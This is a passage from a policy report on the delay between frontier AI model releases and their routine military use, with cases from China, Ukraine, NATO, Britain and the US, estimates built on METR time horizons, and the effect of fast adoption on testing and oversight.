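China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their smaller purchases online. McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack." In May, a research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures.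 In August, another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths.

These notices show that the PLA wants AI tools, but not that it uses them. A request for bids comes before stage 2, and the PLA may reject every bid or get a tool that doesn't work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and they warn that the documents don't show whether any of the proposals led to a system that the PLA adopted. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge a similar limit in their own evidence, yet conclude that it "leaves little doubt" the PLA is moving quickly to deploy military AI. They make this claim while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports. The notices are better evidence that the PLA is trying to deploy military AI than that it is already doing so.

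Counts of the notices also differ. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens that named DeepSeek in six months, on a site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters counted about a dozen from PLA-affiliated organizations during 2025 (Taiwan News, 2025) and could not verify all the ones Cheung had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). Secret purchases don't appear on the site, so the true total could be much higher.

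Even a contract award may not lead to adoption. Cheung and Lau name a small private company, Shanxi 100 Trust, as the winner of one of the biggest contracts for DeepSeek tools. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). In military AI more broadly, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies and established research institutes still led private firms in the awards of 2023 and 2024.

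The requests do suggest that the PLA wants to move quickly. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and gave contractors only three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. If a unit published a request in March 2025, signed a contract in May and the contractor delivered on time, the unit would have had a prototype between August and November, seven to ten months after R1's release. That would be slower than the 35 days Microsoft took to put GPT-5.2 on classified clouds, and similar to the eight months GPT-4o took to reach the Top Secret cloud.

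There are a few signs of actual use in China's defense sector. In May 2025, a senior engineer at the state-owned institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek. A Chinese contractor also claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool for analyzing public information. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports this claim but concludes only that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. Reuters reviewed tenders, patents and research papers and found more dramatic projects, such as packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets by themselves, but a patent for a drone swarm doesn't show that one has been built.

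Chinese military journals contain both praise for DeepSeek's models and doubts about them. According to one paper, DeepSeek uses about 40 percent less energy in training than models like GPT-4, but this is doubtful because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use. Researchers at an artillery academy think DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones. They consider V3, another DeepSeek model, more compact but prone to risky suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the researchers may have meant a smaller derivative. Other evaluators complained of uneven response times and of tests on too few examples. These complaints are probably more informative than the praise, because the people making them had less to gain.

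### What open weights speed up

With a closed model such as ChatGPT, the armed force needs the company's agreement, and someone the company trusts has to install the model inside the military network. With open weights, an engineer working for the force can download the file, check it, carry it across the air gap on a disk and load it onto the force's machines. The developer doesn't have to agree or even know. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes how Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, before they turned to DeepSeek. Meta's license prohibited military use at the time, but it didn't stop them.

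An armed force that holds a model's weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. The supplier cannot retire the model while staff are still building tools on it, as Microsoft planned to do with GPT-4o in its government cloud, or withdraw it over a contract dispute. The force can also train the model further on secret documents without showing them to a company.

Open weights do not remove the need for security approval. The United States has also been free to use open-weight models, but OpenAI's still took about ten months to get approval for sensitive military data in Amazon's government cloud. Some PLA analysts worry that attackers can study a published model for weaknesses, which could make approval slower than for a closed model.

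Processors are another constraint. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of one that the PLA laboratory wanted to run, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at its usual precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes at least two just to hold the model. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. Many PLA notices require Chinese hardware, and Reuters found evidence that PLA affiliates use Huawei's chips. Each unit that wants its own installation needs its own processors, whereas many users can share the processors in a cloud.

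Suitable data is harder to obtain than the model itself. For *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a freely available image-recognition model on pictures from a Chinese dataset of 608 images of American and allied warships, with the radars and missile launchers marked. The model scored 0.93 out of 1 on other pictures from the dataset, but only 0.45 on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea. From nearly overhead, as a satellite would see the ship, it found only 18 percent of the parts it was meant to detect. Anyone could have downloaded the same model within minutes, but turning it into a useful targeting tool would have required pictures that few people outside a navy can collect.

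Staff training takes as long with an open model as with a closed one, and the force may have to provide all of it because no vendor is under contract to help. Political control could slow adoption or speed it up. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and some of its analysts fear that a model whose reasoning nobody can follow will weaken human authority over lethal decisions. But Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI decision aids partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. Leaders who distrust their officers might approve a planning tool sooner than the officers who have to use it would like.

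### Ukraine's short cycle

On 31 July 2025, Ukrainian brigades placed the first orders on DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where combat units choose their own drones and the state pays. Twelve brigades could use it at first, and the initial purchases took less than two weeks, according to Janes. The Defence Procurement Agency's *Military Units Receive Drones via DOT-Chain Defence in Record Time* (2025) reports that in one case that August, drones arrived within five days of the order. The agency explained that a unit may need drones tuned to one radio frequency today and another tomorrow, so a late delivery can be useless.

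A deputy defense minister said that the average wait had fallen from months to ten days by the time the ministry opened the marketplace to 130 brigades in October (UNN's *Ministry of Defense scales up DOT-Chain Defence marketplace*). In 2026 the average was nine days, across 485,000 drones and other items (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*, 2026). These figures come from the ministry, which is proud of the program, but the volume of deliveries makes it unlikely that they reflect only a few showpiece orders.

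Units can also order drones with points they earn for confirmed strikes, so a brigade that uses its drones well gets more of them. Because the brigade chooses the model, a manufacturer whose drones stop working against Russian jamming should soon lose orders. In an ordinary procurement system, the brigade would have to report the problem to a headquarters, which would then have to issue a new requirement.

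New equipment also needs government approval, which Ukraine calls codification. Until 2 March 2026, a product could be approved only if the state had first confirmed that it needed that kind of product (World Law Group, *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products*, 2026). This resembles the American rule that a company can't start on an ATO without an interested Defense Department office. The manufacturer's own quality certificate is now enough for the state to buy drones and small jamming equipment (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*). The ministry approved 1,526 new models of equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same period of 2025 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare*, 2026).

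That list consists of equipment such as drones, ammunition, radios and vehicles. Any AI in them is usually a small model that recognizes targets in camera images. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that developers choose small models because they run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly as the battlefield changes. Ukraine also decided not to regulate military AI, so developers faced no AI-specific approval process (CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*).

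Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) cites a researcher's finding that one or two AI-equipped drones can often hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both Ukraine and Russia struggled to get machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025. Both countries instead expanded their use of drones guided through a long fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Fast procurement helped Ukraine adopt the technology that worked, which for a while was fiber-optic guidance.

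Language models arrived later and with less publicity. In 2026 Ukraine gave every user of DELTA, its battlefield management system, an AI assistant that answers common questions about how to use the software (Компьютерное Обозрение, *АІ-асистент для роботи з DELTA став доступний усім користувачам* (2026)). Most companies had a similar help-desk tool sooner. Ukraine also developed a more ambitious system called Marichka, revealed in July 2026, which is supposed to cut battle planning to minutes (Amir, *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (2026)). A planning tool has to work with a brigade's maps, reports and orders, so units can't order it from a marketplace and start using it nine days later.

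### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from NCIA, the agency that made the purchase, calls it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. A researcher quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called six months "insane by defence standards." NCIA expected staff to begin using the software within 30 days of the April announcement.

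The alliance saved time by not holding a competition. Rozouvan adds in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that nine member countries were already using Maven. NATO was buying a product that its largest member had spent almost eight years developing and trying out, and the six months don't include those years.

NATO's use of Maven developed more slowly. In late August, five months after the purchase, NATO's training center in Norway was still teaching selected staff to use it so that the center could include it in its exercises (NATO’s Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025)). When the software was running at two headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Janes reported. By his account, the alliance had reached stage 4 and was still some way from stage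 6.

Britain has set targets for the time from identifying a need to signing the first contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Changing Face of UK Defence and Security*, the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for two years for major platforms such as frigates, one year for upgrades such as new sensors, and three months for "rapid commercial exploitation," which was to receive at least a tenth of the equipment budget. The previous averages were six years for platforms and three for upgrades. A language model subscription would presumably belong in the three-month group, although the ministry's own example is drones.

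The ministry introduced the three groups on 1 April 2026, UK Defence Journal reports, but it has not committed to a date for meeting the targets. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that "no timescale" had been set (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). The best evidence of progress is a July 2026 letter from the ministry's top civil servant, summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026). In one program for faster buying, which was already quick, the average time to award a contract fell by about an eighth, from 57 days to 50. The investment plan meant to fund the review came out in late June 2026, many months behind schedule, and critics complained that the purchases in it were too slow (Shephard Media's *Nuclear costs crowd out key defence priorities in UK investment plan*).

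British contracts could meet every one of these targets while staff waited years for a usable model. ChatGPT's long wait to reach GenAI.mil came after OpenAI had signed its agreement, so a British three-month target would not have covered that delay.

### Why some forces move faster

War creates immediate demand, but institutions still change slowly. Ukraine's marketplace took its first order nearly three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and the rule about confirmed requirements lasted four years. Israel responded within weeks because it only had to buy more from a supplier whose engineers already worked with its units. A country that expects to catch up once a war starts would need to have its contracts, cloud services and approvals in place beforehand.

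Central control explains less of the difference in speed between armed forces than one might expect. Ukraine's fastest system lets brigades choose, while the center handles only contracts, payment and delivery. China is one of the most centralized states in the world, yet PLA units advertise for their own small DeepSeek projects, which may leave the PLA with hundreds of incompatible tools. Hegseth had the authority to order a 30-day target, but no published American case has met it. A central office seems most useful when it does a tedious job once for everyone, such as approving a cloud or paying the bills.

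Buying from foreign vendors lets armed forces start sooner but makes the later years less certain. Israel and NATO both got working American products without developing them. Ukraine also benefited from Palantir's software, but is now building Marichka to do a job it had left to Palantir. Germany may soon depend on Ukraine in a similar way. In November 2026 it signed a letter of intent to use and help develop DELTA, without access to Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA*, 2026). Germany would get the software quickly but have to find its own data. Ukraine's defense AI chief thinks the advantage will go to "the system that possesses more data and better understands that data" (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026), which would make the data more valuable than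 the software.

Tolerance of failure is probably the most important of these causes, and it is the hardest to copy safely. The PLA's small budgets suggest that it expects many of its experiments to fail. Ukraine accepts manufacturers' own certificates because a bad batch of cheap drones does less harm than a month's delay. Even so, its anti-corruption agency complained in April 2026 of the "uncontrolled arrival of innovative products" in combat units (NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026)). A brigade that gets a bad drone usually finds out the same day and orders a different one. A unit relying on a mistranslated phone call gets no such warning, and the person harmed may be a civilian who had no say in how much risk to accept.

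## What is a realistic estimate of the delay?

A new version of a model that US military staff already use should reach their unclassified desktops in one to three months. A new planning tool on a Secret network should take seven months to almost three years to become part of normal work. These ranges and the ones below are this report's estimates, because published forecasts of military adoption are scarce and cover only individual steps in the process.

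The few forecasts with a known outcome were wrong in both directions. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil about eight weeks later than OpenAI expected, while Maven replaced Claude far sooner than a security contractor had predicted. The 30-day "AI model parity" rule that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists is an order, so it is weak evidence of what will happen.

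### Ranges for the four kinds of use

The table separates updates from first adoption. An update puts a new version into a service that staff already have. First adoption runs from a model's release to routine use of a new kind of tool, meaning that much of the intended staff uses it on most working days. Rewriting doctrine would take longer than either.

| Kind of use | Update | First adoption | Slowest step in first adoption |
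|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 1–3 months | 12–21 months | Staff learning to use it |
| Intelligence and cyber | 1–3 months | 0–3 months for small specialist teams, 14–34 months for ordinary analysts | Installation and accreditation behind the air gap |
| Targeting and planning support | 2–5 months | 7–34 months | Data and training at best, money and authorization at worst |
| AI inside weapons | 1.5–4 years | 2.5–12 years | Testing, and the weapon's own schedule |

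The estimate for office work is the best supported of the four. The range for updates is based on the government clouds, where recent OpenAI models took between 46 and about 90 days to arrive. The lower end assumes that the department starts meeting its 30-day target. For first adoption, building and securing the service takes six to nine months, based on ChatGPT's military version, which took almost seven months from the start of work, by Tucker's account. Contract talks can happen at the same time. Staff then need another six to 12 months to learn the tool. Nine months after GenAI.mil opened, only about one person in six was using it nearly every day.

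The estimate for intelligence work is much weaker. A specialist team may get a model on or before release day, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Mythos. For ordinary analysts, the estimate is 14 to 34 months. The low end combines the eight months GPT-4o took to win approval on an existing Top Secret cloud with six months of learning. The high end combines the 22 months GPT-4 took, which included building the installation, with 12 months of learning. Nobody publishes figures on use at the Top Secret level, so the learning times are based on office work.

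An update to a planning tool takes one to three months to reach the cloud, and staff need another one or two to retest their prompts and workflows. Maven's switch away from Claude took four months, within this total of two to five, though it was backed by a presidential order.

The estimate for weapons has the widest range because no frontier model has a public record there. The low end is the 18 months the US Navy took to develop a sonar update and send it to sea, plus a year of testing with crews. The high end, which applies where the AI has to follow the weapon's own schedule, is the average that GAO found among major programs still waiting to field their weapons. The estimate for updates is also based on the Navy, whose submarines each got new software about every two years and new processors every four. A larger AI model would often need both. Ukraine can put a small recognition model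 into a cheap drone far sooner than these estimates suggest.

Testing takes longest where a failure could kill people. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the usual nine-level scale of technological maturity was designed for hardware. An AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would require each system to pass five further checks, which cover whether it stays within commanders' intent, how well tests support trust in it, who oversees it, whether its data is good enough and whether its operators are ready.

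They also expect safety-critical AI to need thousands of simulated sorties, which simple statistics supports. Testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A simulator might run those overnight, but they would take almost six years at ten live flights a week. A cautious tester would start again with every new version of the model.

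### Two paths to a planning tool on a Secret network

Suppose a US command wants a tool that drafts plans from its own maps, unit reports and supply records, all classified Secret. The delay begins when a laboratory releases the model.

| Step | Optimistic path | Pessimistic path |
|---|---|---|
| Money and contract | Already in place | Months 0–12 |
| Model reaches the Secret cloud | Months 0–1 | Months 0–9, in parallel with the money |
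| Building the tool and connecting data | Months 1–4 | Months 12–20 |
| Authorization | Months 2–4, in parallel with building | Months 16–28, partly in parallel with building |
| Training and exercises | Months 4–7 | Months 28–34 |
| **Routine use** | **After 7 months** | **After 34 months** |

On the optimistic path, the steps add up to nine months, or seven with overlap. The first month matches GPT-5.2's 35 days. The two months for authorization assume that the tool inherits most of its security controls. The three months for training equal one of the exercise cycles that the 18th Airborne Corps used with Maven. The three months for data are an optimistic guess.

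The pessimistic steps add up to 47 months, and overlap saves 13. The estimate includes a year's wait for money, about half of the full budget cycle, because a command can usually find some in its existing accounts. GPT-4o took nine months to reach the Secret cloud, so the estimate uses that figure. The 12 months for authorization is the middle of the Air Force's 6-to-18-month range. The eight months for the data is another guess, based on how scattered the data is.

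The pessimistic path would take 34 months even if the model had arrived on the first day, because the command couldn't start building until it had money. Meeting the 30-day target therefore wouldn't shorten this path. The target matters much more to a command that already has the contract, the connections and the trained staff. Many commands now have all three, at least inside Maven. Harper reports that a Pentagon official said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users.

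Claude's history falls between the two paths. If the Washington Post's sources are right that it became a daily tool in 2025, that happened 10 to 22 months after the release of Claude 3.

### How far behind is an old model?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI itself usually takes much less time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are currently doubling about every 3.6 months.

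If that rate holds, a model that is L months old is behind the newest ones by a factor of 2^(L/3.6). The last column of the table uses the slower rate that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months.

| Lag | Example | Factor at 3.6 months | Factor at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | GPT-5.2 on classified clouds | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 180 days | GPT-5.4 on GenAI.mil | 3.1 | 1.8 |
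| 203 days | ChatGPT's wait after its announcement | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 14 months | GPT-4 on the Top Secret cloud | 15 | 4 |
| 24 months | Claude 3, if Maven still ran it in the Iran war | 100 | 11 |

Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On that basis, a 180-day-old model should manage tasks of about nine hours, and a two-year-old model tasks of about 16 minutes.

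However, the factor for old models is probably too high. For March 2025, 20 months before November 2026, the formula gives a horizon of 34 minutes, but METR's figure was about an hour. Progress was slower for part of those 20 months, and METR has since changed its tasks.

The capability gap depends on the age of the model in use, not on how long the military took to adopt its first one. On the pessimistic path, a command that could not replace its original model would begin routine work about 700 times behind the frontier. If its authorization let it switch to newer models when they reached the Secret cloud, nine months after release, it would be about six times behind. The rules on updates therefore affect capability more than the 34-month delay does.

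Models in use will also be older if a service rarely replaces them. A service that takes two months to install each new model, and does so twice a year, will be running models between two and eight months old. Its users will be 1.5 times behind just after an update and almost five times behind just before the next. Even a recent model can lag if its maker has fallen behind other laboratories. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that depending on a single model was a mistake partly because its maker might not have "kept up with the frontier."

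### Limits of the calculation

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score most of the results. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so they resemble a freelancer's times more than an experienced employee's. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier work, and a staff officer's work is messier than most. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

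METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. This supports the calculation, because the factor depends on the rate of growth, not the level. But *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four measures had sped up, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. On those three, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure had not sped up. If AI is improving more slowly at intelligence analysis and planning than at programming, old models are less far behind in those jobs.

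The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But changing a doubling time of 3.6 months by up to 10 percent would put the growth in time horizons over two years anywhere between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

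Equal multiples in time horizon don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with models from before 2025.

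The most serious objection comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's AI could handle and 41 times as long as those Google's could. The length of real tasks OpenAI's AI could handle also grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If military work is more like the work inside these companies than like METR's tests, a two-year-old model is well behind, but not 100 times behind.

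Military value may not track any of these numbers. A year-old model can summarize a leave policy well, and a newer one does little for a planner who spends their time collecting data. The gap probably matters most in cyber work, which METR's tasks partly cover, because a newer model may find a flaw that an older one would miss however long it searched.

### Theories of slow adoption

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that which armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organization has to change. His adoption-capacity theory fits the American record well if it is applied to each stage of adoption separately. Money hardly limited access to chatbots, and many staff soon tried one. Regular use, which requires people to change how they work, spread much more slowly. Money matters more on classified networks, which use separate processors.

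In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) think that theories of this kind suit a single innovation, such as the aircraft carrier, better than a general-purpose technology like electricity. A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving for a long time, and brings its full benefit only when other things change around it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized their power supply. Armed forces took many decades to adopt electricity across their branches.

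Using a chatbot to draft emails is rather like installing that first electric motor. Redesigning workflows around AI, as the Department of War memorandum requires, is closer to rebuilding the factory, and it is the part of the memorandum with no deadline.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the benefits go mainly to armed forces connected to a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its armed forces could not take full advantage of the technology.

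Israel does not fit this argument well. It had no leading AI laboratory, yet its army was buying GPT-4 before US intelligence agencies had their own installation of the model. Apparently an armed force can buy access to another country's AI industry, at least for as long as the supplier agrees.

Other scholars, including Horowitz, have suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly to weaker powers because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. China's quick requests for DeepSeek tools support this for access, but not yet for absorption.

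"AI as Normal Technology," by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides AI progress into invention, innovation (turning a method into products), adoption by users, and diffusion, in which organizations, laws and habits change. They expect the whole process to take decades, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. A slide in Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* reads "Big gap between models and products," and the military record supports this. GPT-5.4, for instance, was approved in Amazon's cloud well before GenAI.mil had a product that used it.

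But four years of frontier models can't confirm a forecast about decades, and the early stages have gone faster than "decades" suggests. Claude was used in a war less than 16 months after it was first deployed on a classified network. The argument is also limited in scope. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how people and AI will divide up work does not apply to superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. If models become able to do most of a planner's job, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how long armed forces take to use them.

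### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can do some of the work of installing itself, whereas people had to rewire factories. It can write the software that connects a model to military data, draft the security documents and tutor new users. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program that will use AI to manage the classification of information. The memo behind it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Faster classification decisions could release data that a planning tool needs.

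On the pessimistic path, AI might cut the total from 34 months to 26. Suppose it shortens the building work from eight months to two. Suppose it also shortens authorization from 12 months to seven, by reducing documents and assessment from eight months to three while the wait for the official stays at four. If authorization starts halfway through the shorter building period, it ends in month 20, and six months of exercises follow. That is a useful saving, but the command still spends a year waiting for money, and soldiers still need exercises to learn what the tool gets wrong.

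A better model could save more time by working with the data as it is, whereas the best tool in the Air Force's planning experiment needed the data cleaned first. This would remove much of the hardest step on the optimistic path. Current models can probably do a good deal of this, though someone would have to give them access to the data and check the results.

Faster progress in AI could cancel out the gain from a shorter delay. A military that runs models 12 months old while capabilities double every seven months is 3.3 times behind the frontier. If it cuts the delay to nine months but the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, it is 5.7 times behind.

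## What do these delays mean for oversight?

The months between a model's public release and its military use could give people time to check it. Most of that time goes to contracts, queues, security paperwork and installation, none of which shows whether the model gives good advice. Cutting the weeks spent testing the model's answers would weaken oversight, but speeding up the other steps would not necessarily do so.

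### Five checks and how long they take

For at least some models, the department tests performance, meaning the quality of the answers, separately from security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. This description comes from Anthropic's own evidence, which the department didn't rebut. The department doesn't publish how long these tests usually take or what score a model needs to pass.

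In operational testing, the soldiers or sailors who will use a system try the whole system in realistic conditions. US law requires this testing for major weapon programs before full production, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees it. The testing can be very slow. In the Navy's sonar program, some software went more than two years without a completed test.

In a legal review, military lawyers decide whether a new weapon, used as intended, would comply with the law of war. The process suits missiles, whose designs rarely change. A language model that drafts a list of targets is not obviously a weapon, so it may never get a legal review. If lawyers do approve a weapon that contains a language model, somebody has to decide whether their opinion still holds when the model changes.

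Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds a review by senior officials. The 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. For most of these, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before development starts and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it wouldn't normally require this review for Maven, where people choose the targets.

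Congress can hold hearings, demand reports, refuse money or change the law, but it usually acts after the event. On 2 July, two months after the department announced the agreements for AI on classified networks, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to the department about them, but one senator's letter can't compel an answer.

| Check | Known timing | Does it fit in 30 days? | Does it fit in three or four months? |
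|---|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | No standard; hours for automated questions, weeks or months if experts grade the answers | Yes, if the test already exists | Usually |
| Operational testing | More than two years for some sonar software | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Legal review of weapons | No published figure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No published figure | Unknown | Unknown |
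| Congressional scrutiny | Two months for a letter, about a year for an audit or a defense law | No | Only a letter |

The last column is a rough guide to how long a version stays new. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about 12 weeks after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.6 about 18 weeks after that. But a version can remain usable for much longer. The first GPT-4o was due to be withdrawn nearly 19 months after its approval for sensitive military data in Microsoft's government cloud. An armed force has time for most of these checks if it keeps a model for a year, but for very few if it always wants the newest version.

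### A three-month test of a two-month model

Suppose a laboratory releases a new version of its model every two months, and the department meets its 30-day target every time. Version A comes out on 1 March and reaches a planning staff on 31 March. Testers spend April, May and June evaluating how well it drafts supply plans. Version B comes out on 1 May and replaces A on 31 May. The testers deliver their report on A on 30 June, a month after the staff stopped using it.

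They could start again with B, but C will replace it on 31 July, two months before they would finish. Judge Gregory Katsas described the same difficulty when the dispute between Anthropic and the department reached a federal appeals court. He said AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

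The staff could instead refuse to use any version until the testers have finished with it. They would get A on 1 July, when it was four months old, and B on 1 October, when it was five months old. Each would stay in use for three months while the testers worked on the next one, so the staff's model would be between four and eight months old. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for its own tasks, frontier models would be roughly two to five times as capable as the staff's model.

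It would be better to write the test once and reuse it on each new model. Suppose the testers spend ten of their 13 weeks writing realistic tasks and agreeing on what a good plan looks like, and the other three running the tasks and grading the results. They finish writing around 9 June, when B is already in use, so they run the tasks on B, and their 30 June report covers the model the staff have. Testing each later version takes only three weeks, which fits within the 30-day target if the laboratory hands over the model on release day.

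Testing every model on the same set of tasks would save time, but it could miss new kinds of failure that the testers did not anticipate when they wrote the tasks. Testers would have to add some tasks for each new model and keep all of the tasks from the laboratories, which might otherwise train on them.

### Fewer testers and a preference for speed

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of good systems to troops. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (August 2026)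 cites a USNI News report that the office's budget was cut by 80 percent.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO did the review because a Senate committee asked for it, and published it 13 months after the order.

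The cut matters most for AI inside weapons, because the office spends its time on weapon programs and would rarely review a chatbot for drafting emails. Even before the cut, the office could not guarantee proper testing, and it failed to get the Navy to finish its sonar tests. But its independence was valuable even when it had little power, because the services run their own tests and want their programs to succeed. Testing a weapon with a language model inside would also require expertise that few testers have, and the office was already short of expertise for its existing work.

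Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment," also called military AI a race in which "speed wins," according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The ranking doesn't abolish any test, but an official with a worrying test result and a deadline can infer from it that the secretary would rather field a flawed system than delay a sound one.

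The memorandum's public text doesn't define alignment. Browne and Bailey define it as how far a system's behavior matches commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. Unlike Hegseth, they rank misalignment as a greater risk than delay, and they would not field a system until its commanders were satisfied with its alignment. They accept that this takes time and that nobody can prove complete alignment. They were writing about narrow AI in combat systems, where a mistake can kill somebody immediately, while Hegseth's ranking covers everything from chatbots to drone swarms. His ranking is reasonable for a system that handles leave policies but much harder to defend for one used in targeting.

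Hegseth did order one new kind of test, giving the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity." In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, its technology policy director, Mark Dalton, called the deadline unrealistic. He agreed that the military needs factually accurate answers, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions. An accuracy test for supply plans would be easier to write and probably more useful.

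Congress has pushed for both faster approval and closer assessment. The defense law for fiscal 2026 set deadlines for the officials who approve cloud services. It also gave the department until June 2026 to form a team to assess AI models and until June 2027, when GPT-5.6 will be 11 months old, to produce a common assessment framework. The House's bill for fiscal 2027 proposes a separate framework for authorizing AI systems rapidly.

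### Continuous benchmarking

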